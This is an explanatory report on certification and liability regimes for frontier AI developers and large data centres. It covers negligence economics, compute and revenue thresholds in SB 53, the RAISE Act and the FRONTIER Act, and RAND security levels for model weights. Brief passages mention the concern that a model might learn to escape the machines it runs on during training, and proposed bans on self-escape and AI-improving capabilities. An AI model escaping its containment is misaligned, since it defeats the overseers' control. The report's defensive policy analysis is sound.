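# Certification and liability frameworks for large AI data centres and frontier developers

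## What certification and liability are meant to do

Certification and liability are two ways for a government to make AI companies take account of harm to outsiders. Certification happens before any harm, when an authorised body examines a facility or company and finds that it meets a stated standard. Liability comes afterwards, when a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it. Regulators have long certified aircraft before they carry passengers, and courts have long made careless drivers pay the people they injure. In the 2020s, campaigners, scholars and legislators began to propose both tools for frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, and for the data centres where those models are trained and run.

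Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. The total number of operations is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), while FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s, without pause or waste, would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California law, but a data centre with 100,000 such chips would need less than twelve days. So the largest training runs happen in a few places that are hard to hide. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, says computing power is also easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because officials can measure it and the supply chain for the chips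 is highly centralised.

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Meta had restricted access to its LLaMA model, but in early March 2023 someone leaked the weights online. Meta still did not know who had done it when the Future of Life Institute published its paper that April.

The developer and the data centre operator are often different companies. Google trains its models in its own buildings, but Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has long trained in Microsoft's data centres. Chips, power and land cost so much that a young company finds it quicker to rent from a firm that already has them. This complicates any set of rules, because the operator controls physical access, the network and the electricity but may know little about what its tenant is training, while the developer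 knows the model but may have no say over physical security.

### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

A company that trains a dangerous model collects the revenue, but third parties bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality. Weil, a law professor who favours liability, considers it the core policy problem of frontier AI, and gives the example of a system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon.

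In the standard model, described in Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a company spends x on care, and an accident that would cause harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. A company that never pays for the harm minimises x alone, so it spends nothing on care.

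Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would do $10 billion of harm. Its probability is 1 per cent with no spending on safety, 0.4 per cent with $30 million of testing, and 0.2 per cent with $60 million. Adding the testing bill to the expected harm gives totals of $100 million, $70 million and $80 million. The right amount to spend is therefore $30 million, because a further $30 million would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. A company that bears none of the harm has no financial reason to spend even the first $30 million.

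Real developers have some reasons of their own to invest in safety, because accidents drive away customers and a good deal of safety work pays for itself. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, said on the podcast Manifold in 2024 that practically every advance in safety is used directly to make models more capable, since a developer who understands a model better can also improve it. If he is right, developers will underinvest most in precautions that protect outsiders but don't improve the product.

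Competition and slow regulation also push developers to underinvest in safety. A developer that slows down to test may lose its lead to one that does not, and technology moves faster than the agencies that might set a common pace. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists both, together with developers' inability to pay for the largest harms, as the main causes of underinvestment. The case for a shortfall rests on incentives, because direct evidence is thinner than confident statements of it suggest. The Future of Life Institute compared nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022 with an estimated 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, but its footnote calls that estimate a probable lower bound. The comparison also does not show what the right ratio would be. Finding that would require knowing p(x), which nobody has measured for a catastrophe.

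A regulator can correct them by ordering the company to spend the $30 million. Alternatively, a court can make the company pay for harm and leave it to work out the $30 million for itself. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so its costs become x + p(x)h and its interest coincides with society's. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If the court sets that standard at $30 million, the company spends $30 million to avoid liability. Both rules lead to the same level of care, but they differ in how much of the risky activity goes on, because a careful company under negligence pays nothing for the harm that remains. For example, a developer that trained twice as many models, each with due care, would double the expected harm and owe nothing for it.

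### Choosing between rules and lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine when a society should rely on rules and when it should rely on lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer.

To order the right precaution, an agency must know what precautions cost and how well they work. A court applying negligence must work out the same thing after the event, but under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. A frontier developer knows far more about its models than any agency does, which favours liability. Even so, the Future of Life Institute points out that AI systems can behave in ways their own developers do not understand well. Much of what developers do know also stays inside the company. *Catastrophic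 Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that fuller documentation would both help overseers and lower responsible developers' legal exposure.

Limited ability to pay weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the developer in the example has assets of $2 billion, the $10 billion accident would cost it only $2 billion. Its expected damages are $20 million if it spends nothing on precautions. Spending $30 million would bring its total expected cost to $38 million, so it spends nothing. With frontier AI, the gap between damages and assets could be far wider. Noema describes a system that kills a million people, where damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

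An injurer may also escape suit because victims do not know what hurt them or cannot prove it. Shavell gives the example of people who breathe an odourless carcinogen. Some harms from frontier AI would be about as hard to trace. For example, a developer might publish details that let its rivals catch up, and the leaders might respond by cutting corners. LawAI considers that chain too indirect for a claim against the first developer, even if it ends in disaster. Human extinction would rule out liability entirely, because no one would be left to bring a claim.

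Liability is usually cheaper to administer than certification, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors must be paid every year. The saving seems small for frontier AI, because there are few developers and few very large data centres to inspect, and a single catastrophe could require courts to assess damages for millions of people.

Differences in knowledge about the risks therefore favour holding developers liable, while the risk of bankruptcy and the chance of escaping suit favour rules. Cost does not strongly favour either. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort, but that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment need to be directly constrained in important ways. The worst outcomes of frontier AI look much more like those hazards than like the typical tort.

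Scholars of AI law still disagree about whether liability or regulation should play the main role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs, which includes negligence) an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one. Weil replies that liability deals with the externality directly. The two sides are partly thinking of different kinds of harm. Weil's argument is stronger for harms that a rich company could pay for, such as a fraud or a computer intrusion, because no regulator has to guess the right precaution in advance. When the harm would be many times the company's worth, the threat of damages loses most of its force, so someone has to require the precaution beforehand.

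Governments can use certification and liability together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulation alone fails because the regulator knows too little, that liability alone fails because some injurers cannot pay or are never sued, and that using both is generally better. A minimum standard requires precautions from companies that would otherwise skip them because bankruptcy would limit the damages they pay. The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to exceed the minimum if it knows its model is unusually dangerous.

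### Registration, audit, certification and licence

"Rules before harm" covers several quite different demands, and proposals for AI often run them together. Cars supply an example of each.

Registration lets the authorities know that something exists and who is responsible for it. A car's number plate, for example, identifies its keeper but does not show whether the brakes work. For a data centre, registration might mean reporting its location, owner and number of chips.

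An audit is an examination by an outsider, who reports the findings. For example, someone buying a used car might pay a mechanic to inspect it and list its faults, but can still buy the car whatever the mechanic finds.

Certification is a pass-or-fail judgement against a standard. In Britain, for example, authorised garages test most cars over three years old once a year and issue certificates to those that meet the legal minimum. Certification can also be voluntary, as when a manufacturer certifies used cars to reassure buyers.

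A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A driving licence, for example, requires passing a test.

A certificate becomes similar to a licence once the law makes it compulsory. Driving an untested car is generally an offence in Britain, so the test certificate partly serves as a licence. Whether "AI certification" amounts to licensing therefore depends on what happens to a company that fails or never applies. If the company only loses some customers, the scheme is a quality mark, but if it may not train or release its model, the scheme is in effect a licence.

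### How the two came to be paired

In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a list of policy recommendations, the first of which was mandatory certification for some AI systems. Three weeks earlier it had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments, and the list set out what governments should do during the pause. Accredited outside auditors would examine general-purpose systems, systems trained with large amounts of compute, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. No such system could go into use without a certificate, and the developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. The institute modelled its proposal on the European Union's draft AI Act, which it contrasted with the voluntary American framework, under which a company could simply accept the risks it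 created for others.

The institute's second recommendation was that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a completed risk assessment, and monitor its use in data centres. Its fourth was that developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. Developers could also share joint and several liability with the companies that deploy their systems, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. The institute justified the measure as a cost for failing to exercise necessary diligence, but that describes negligence, whereas strict liability would also apply to developers who had been diligent.

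Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, had listed six priorities of his own on his website by the spring of 2024, and he discussed them on Manifold. Data centre certification was first and liability laws were third. The others were limits on the speed at which AI systems run, labels on AI output, veto committees, and a global off-switch. He had been thinking about hardware since at least 2019, when Palladium published an interview with him, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*.

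The institute would certify an AI system before its release, whereas Tallinn would certify the data centre before training starts. He worries about the months of training, when a model might learn to break out of the machines it runs on and nobody can guarantee that it will not. Ideally, the certificate would confirm that the hardware has built-in constraints. He suggested chips that shut down unless they regularly receive signed digital tokens, much as biologists engineer organisms to die without a chemical not found in nature. He called this a high-level sketch.

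Tallinn wanted liability law to pass responsibility back to whoever can most easily fix the problem. Legal scholars call this party the "least-cost avoider", a term Shavell traces to early work including Guido Calabresi's in 1970. When the developer and operator are separate companies, it could be either of them. The operator may be best placed to prevent the theft of a model by improving security, while the developer is best placed to train a model not to give instructions for a weapon. Neither Tallinn in the interview nor the institute in its paper discussed how certification and liability should interact, for instance whether a certified company should face fewer lawsuits.

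### The law in December 2026

Legislators have so far enacted milder rules than either proposal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

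Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act follows the Californian model closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both acts rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires a developer in California to describe how it uses outside assessors, but does not require it to hire any. Neither state requires a certificate or licence before a company trains or releases a model. Neither act gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue, so they must rely on the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

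## Which data centres and developers would be covered

Drafters have used three measures to decide which data centres and developers a certification or liability scheme covers: a facility's computing rate, a model's training compute, and a company's revenue or spending. Computing rate indicates how fast someone could train a model at the facility, and revenue or spending indicates how easily the company could pay for testing and auditors.

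Most American proposals borrow from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second (Federal Register, 2023). The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, traces the high training thresholds in later US bills to that order. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept a threshold for models but dropped the one for clusters, so they place duties only on developers. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligent AI, would bring back the facility threshold at a thousandth of the old level. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes one licence for data centres and cloud providers and another for developers.

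Several schemes add a financial test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has three tiers, and developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. Illinois SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has no revenue test but sets its threshold by either the cost of computing or the number of operations. Anthropic has not published its draft AEGIS Act, but a company spokesperson told Reuters, in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), that the draft represents the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The table takes the draft's coverage figures from that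 framework, as the law firm Baker Botts does in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Scheme | Status | Facility | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | Proposal | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | No test |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with links above 100 Gbit/s | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | No test |
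| SB 53, frontier developer | In force | No test | 10^26 operations | No test |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | In force | No test | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | House bill | No test | 10^26 operations | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large | House bill | No test | 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
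| FRONTIER Act, very large | House bill | No test | 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Draft AEGIS Act | Private draft | No test | 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill, as introduced | No test | 10^26 operations, or computing costs above $100 million | No test |

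### What the facility thresholds catch

Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a reference chip, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100 H100s, which fit into thirteen ordinary eight-chip servers. The executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

Chips fall short of their theoretical speed because they spend part of a training run waiting for data. At 40 per cent of that speed, a facility at ControlAI's threshold would perform 4 × 10^16 useful operations a second and take about 79 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A facility at the executive order's threshold would take about 29 days.

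Even a model at ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take the 100-chip facility almost eight years to train. Finishing in three months would take about 3,200 chips. A data centre with between 100 and roughly 3,000 H100s would therefore need a licence even though it could not train a licensable model by itself in any useful time. Many of these facilities run only other kinds of heavy computing, such as the climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives as examples. A threshold that low might suit a register, which would only require operators to fill in a form, but ControlAI uses it for licensing.

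The executive order's threshold for computing clusters, by contrast, was too high. Globaia, which republishes data from the research group Epoch AI, lists a site in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older chips, about a ninth of the computing capacity the order required. On the same 40 per cent assumption, that site could train a 10^25 model in 25 days and a 10^26 model in a little over eight months. It would have fallen below the order's cluster threshold even though it could produce a model above the order's model threshold. The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold also depends on numerical precision. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and because the order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, a strict reader could have put the threshold at 50,000 chips.

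No known site had 100,000 H100s when Biden signed the order. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 became the first in September 2024, and the computing capacity of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. If the trend has held, the largest site now has the equivalent of about 1.4 million, fourteen times the order's threshold.

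A few dozen facilities worldwide probably exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the sites in its database were running 5.2 million of them by March 2026. Those 5.2 million could fill at most 52 facilities of 100,000 each. The actual number is lower because some sites are far bigger, and the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* averaged about 190,000. Epoch has concentrated on finding the largest sites and doubts that it has missed many. The estimate of a few dozen also allows for growth since March.

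The number of sites above 10^17 is much less certain, because it depends on how the other 15 million chips are distributed. There would be 3,000 remaining sites if they average 5,000 chips each, and 15,000 if they average 1,000. Either way, ControlAI's licence would apply to thousands of facilities, most of which would contain nothing of interest to an inspector.

### Which developers cross the thresholds

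Training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which is a minimum because companies do not disclose everything. Several dozen developers may well have crossed that threshold by now.

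At the same rent of $2 an hour for H100-level computing, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so fewer developers would reach this threshold. Ten to twenty worldwide seems a reasonable guess, though few companies publish the figures needed to check it. The rent also affects which threshold a developer reaches first under Illinois SB 3444, which has a $100 million cost threshold as an alternative to 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, a developer reaches the cost threshold at about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent falls below $1.44 an hour, the developer reaches 10^26 operations first, and the cost threshold no longer matters.

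The money tests further reduce the number of developers covered. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (Canary Institute, 2026) estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover roughly five companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all appear rich enough to qualify, so the exact number depends on which of them have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and on whether the bill would apply to Chinese companies that sell to Americans. SB 53's upper tier probably covers about ten developers. The draft AEGIS Act would cover perhaps a dozen, because its money test offsets most of the effect of its lower compute threshold.

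Small differences in drafting can change how a developer is regulated. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The Canary Institute, with Safe Superintelligence in mind, complained that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have missed such a company because it relied on revenue alone. The Act as introduced would cover the laboratory, but only in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require developers to meet both revenue and spending thresholds. SB 53 would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, with lighter duties. The AEGIS framework would cover it in full because a developer needs to meet only one of the two thresholds.

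### The dispute over compute thresholds

Regulators mainly want to know whether a model is dangerous, so Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct. But he notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. Compute use also correlates with a developer's resources, so the burden falls on companies that can bear it, and only a few of them can carry out a frontier run, once or twice a year. Belfield's case for regulating by compute assumes that capability will keep depending heavily on compute. He says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many places.

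More efficient algorithms are the most serious difficulty. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and the rent would fall from $139 million to $17 million even if chips became no cheaper. Two models of equal ability may also require very different amounts of compute today. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes that a model's design and training method can greatly change the amount, and that training on images and sound as well as text can raise it.

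Ansari estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months, which would take it from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations in two years. As other companies follow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it makes the efficiency problem worse. A fixed threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at the same time, and no single number fixes both problems.

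By splitting a training run across sites, a developer can avoid a facility threshold more easily than a model threshold. The executive order counted only machines in one data centre, so a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have stayed below 10^20 in both. A model threshold counts all the operations used in training, wherever they take place. However, regulators would have to rely on the developer for that total. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check it. A customer that rents from several cloud providers can also prevent any one of them from seeing the whole run.

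SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by stopping that run just short of 10^26 operations. Both also combine the finances of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid coverage by using a subsidiary. However, SB 53 includes both direct and indirect control in its definition of an affiliate, while the FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act leaves out subsidiaries that the developer owns directly, which looks like a drafting error.

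SB 53 is harder to apply when a company takes another firm's open model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The result is a frontier model under the law. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to meet the threshold, so on a plain reading no frontier developer is responsible for the model.

Developers can get round these rules more thoroughly through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the new one took 10^25, the new model may have much of the stronger model's ability while staying far below the threshold. Aggregation does not obviously help, because the developer has built a separate model rather than modified the old one.

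Tests based on the company could help here, but most existing ones don't. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the revenue and spending tests only narrow the group of developers that already meet the compute test, and the main safety duties apply to each developer's frontier models. Anthropic's framework goes further, because a covered developer's regular risk report would include every model it offers to the public, whatever its size. That would cover a large company's own distilled models, but not a small outsider's copies of them.

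The training total excludes the computing used to run a finished model. A developer can get better results from a model below the training threshold by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. Only a facility test counts this computing, because chips add to a building's computing rate whether they are training models or running them.

Some models may be dangerous even if they are trained with too little compute to reach any general threshold. The executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. ControlAI's 100-chip facility could perform that many in 29 days, and this justifies its low facility threshold better than any argument about large general models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent threshold. They apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general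 use, so a specialised biological model could fall outside them however much compute its training took.

ControlAI would deal with small models by prohibiting certain capabilities, including escaping the systems that contain a model and improving other AI systems. Belfield's objection applies to this approach, since a regulator may learn that a model has a forbidden ability only once the model exists. Compute seems best suited to deciding which models to examine first. A mistake there would mean an unnecessary test or a missed one, and regulators can include other models later if evidence shows they have dangerous abilities. The California legislature acknowledged the limits of its threshold in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

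When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic uses a threshold of 10^25 and says that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

Coverage therefore depends largely on who can raise or lower the threshold. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature must enact them. Anthropic's proposal would have a federal agency review its criteria at least annually. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also sets its initial threshold at 10^26. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*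 reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and decide whether to increase them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which would require Congress to pass another law. The restriction prevents officials from extending the office's reach without a vote. The Canary Institute still wants the direction reversed so that the compute threshold can be lowered, and its argument is stronger given the evidence about efficiency.

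The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The changes it lists concern state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help to build their successors, and none of them alters the thresholds.

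## Certifying that a data centre is secure

A security certificate for a data centre would confirm that a named class of attacker is unlikely to be able to steal the model weights inside or tamper with the chips. The assessor has to name the class because no building is secure against everyone. A locked door and good passwords will stop an amateur, but not an intelligence service that has bribed a technician. The certificate would not cover how customers use the computing power, which takes other methods to find out, or whether the models themselves are dangerous.

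Model weights suit this kind of protection better than most secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because a thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and needs only the chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights might reveal. Weights are also harder to steal than a new training method, because a frontier model takes up terabytes while a method can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate scale for protecting such ideas, so a certificate for weights would not cover them.

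### RAND's five security levels

For its work on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. The experts helped score how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. It assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents, and each level also includes the defences of the levels below. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed the measures in the last row of the table.

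| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, a cloud provider's ordinary physical security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strictly limited access to weights, software that makes copying hard, an elite outside team hired to break in |
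| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on output, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, shielded rooms and racks, tamper-resistant chips |

SL3 is a large step up from SL2 because SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, a developer has to assume that the thief may be one of its own engineers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The companies do not publish their levels.

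RAND did not design the levels for certification, and says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts also disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do. Many of those with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A certifier's evidence would therefore be weakest at SL5, where a theft would matter most.

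### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

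The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. It covers 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. A real facility would need many more, because Thiergart and colleagues included only those that take years to prepare. About ten of the 43 mostly refer readers to NIST's existing advice on supply chains, but several of the others would change how a data centre works.

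One control caps the rate at which data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network where the model runs. Hardware enforces the cap, so it should hold even if attackers get past the other defences. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a rate. At 100 kilobits a second, for example, copying out two terabytes of weights would take five years, yet the connection could still carry about 2,000 words of the model's answers every second. An attacker who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 15 months. The method stops working if the model is small or if the enclave has to send out a lot of data.

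Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secured area unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. Anyone else, including a vendor's technician, needs a fully cleared escort throughout the visit.

The draft would also require changes to AI chips. If a host computer can read the memory of its AI chip, whoever controls the host can read the weights. Data would therefore reach the chip encrypted, and the chip would block the host from reading its memory before decrypting the data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement, because their memory isolation relies on the host's processor. Computers also give off faint radio signals from which a skilled eavesdropper can recover secrets, so the draft requires shielded rooms, and racks that cut those signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power.

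Some security features cannot easily be added after a data centre is built. The secured area needs an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, and every pipe and cable must enter without breaking the seal. A chipmaker cannot change how a chip controls its memory once the design has gone to the factory. So an assessor who first sees the facility on opening day may have to refuse the certificate.

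The draft would also restrict how a company could use the building. A developer could train a model there and use it for research, but could not sell access to it over the internet from the same network, because that network has no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access to it. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since each enclave must sit in a single facility and large transfers must travel on encrypted disks.

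### One facility, from drawings to withdrawal

Suppose an operator planning a data centre for a single developer wants an SL5 certificate, which nobody issues yet. The steps below combine the draft's requirements with the regimes that Mitch, Malone and colleagues sketched in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) after studying security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals and other industries.

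The data centre's operator and the AI developer first decide what the certification will cover. It should cover everything with a network path to the model's weights, including terminals in the developer's San Francisco office. The operator cannot apply alone, because the developer employs the researchers and writes the code that runs on the chips. The two companies can agree on the scope today, but no public authority can tell them which security level their model needs.

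Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager reviews the drawings and the contract for the chips before construction starts. The US officials who accredit rooms for classified intelligence would be best qualified to review the building, since the draft borrows its construction rules from theirs, but they protect the government's secrets, not a company's. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Outsiders would have little reason to rely on it, because the reviewer would work for the company that pays for any changes.

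Inspectors then compare the finished building with the drawings. They look for gaps in the shielding, try the interlocking doors, time the guards' response to an alarm and X-ray some components for signs of tampering. Auditors for FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, could already check the procedures and access records, but few are likely to have measured radio leakage from a rack of AI chips.

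Next, testers attack the facility. One team might try to talk its way past the entrance while another, given an insider's password, tries to smuggle out a dummy file the size of the model. Engineers test a sample of the chips to confirm that the host cannot read their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware. Private firms can probably run these tests up to about SL3. Imitating attacks by the most capable states would take people with similar skills, most of whom work for governments. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government penetration testing.

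Mitch and colleagues describe two bodies that could issue a certificate to a facility that passes, though neither exists today. A new institute in the Commerce Department could approve facilities under an act of Congress, or an industry body could review an outside auditor's report and list the facility in a public register. In either case, the certificate should state the security level, the buildings and networks covered, and the date.

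The certificate starts to go out of date as soon as it is issued, because staff leave, chips fail and every software update changes the system. The draft would have the company re-screen its most trusted staff every 13 months and have the chips continually provide cryptographic proof that they are running approved software. Today's auditors could visit annually and read those records between visits.

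Suppose that in the second year an auditor finds a wireless card that technicians installed for convenience. The issuer sets a deadline for removing it and finding out what it exposed. If the operator misses the deadline, the issuer suspends the certificate and then withdraws it. A government regulator could also impose fines or order the facility to stop operating. The weights would still be on the disks after a shutdown, where they could be stolen, so the order should also require the developer to move or erase them.

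### What existing standards leave out

Operators can already obtain several certificates, but none was designed to show that a large AI data centre is secure. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 cover information security in general. Germany's federal security office has issued a 2026 edition of C5, its criteria for cloud computing, which many service providers must meet by law, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. The trade association TIA (2026) is developing an industry-led certification for the quality of data centres.

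The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53, for assumptions that do not hold in a data centre where a single owner trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well in their intended settings, which do not include AI training. For example, they concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building, while a training run produces enormous traffic between the chips inside, often too much for ordinary monitoring tools to inspect. They also do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training so that the run can restart after a failure. A thief who takes a checkpoint has the model as it stood at that moment. The network that administrators use to restart machines and update firmware is another weak point, because an intruder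 there could spread through the whole cluster.

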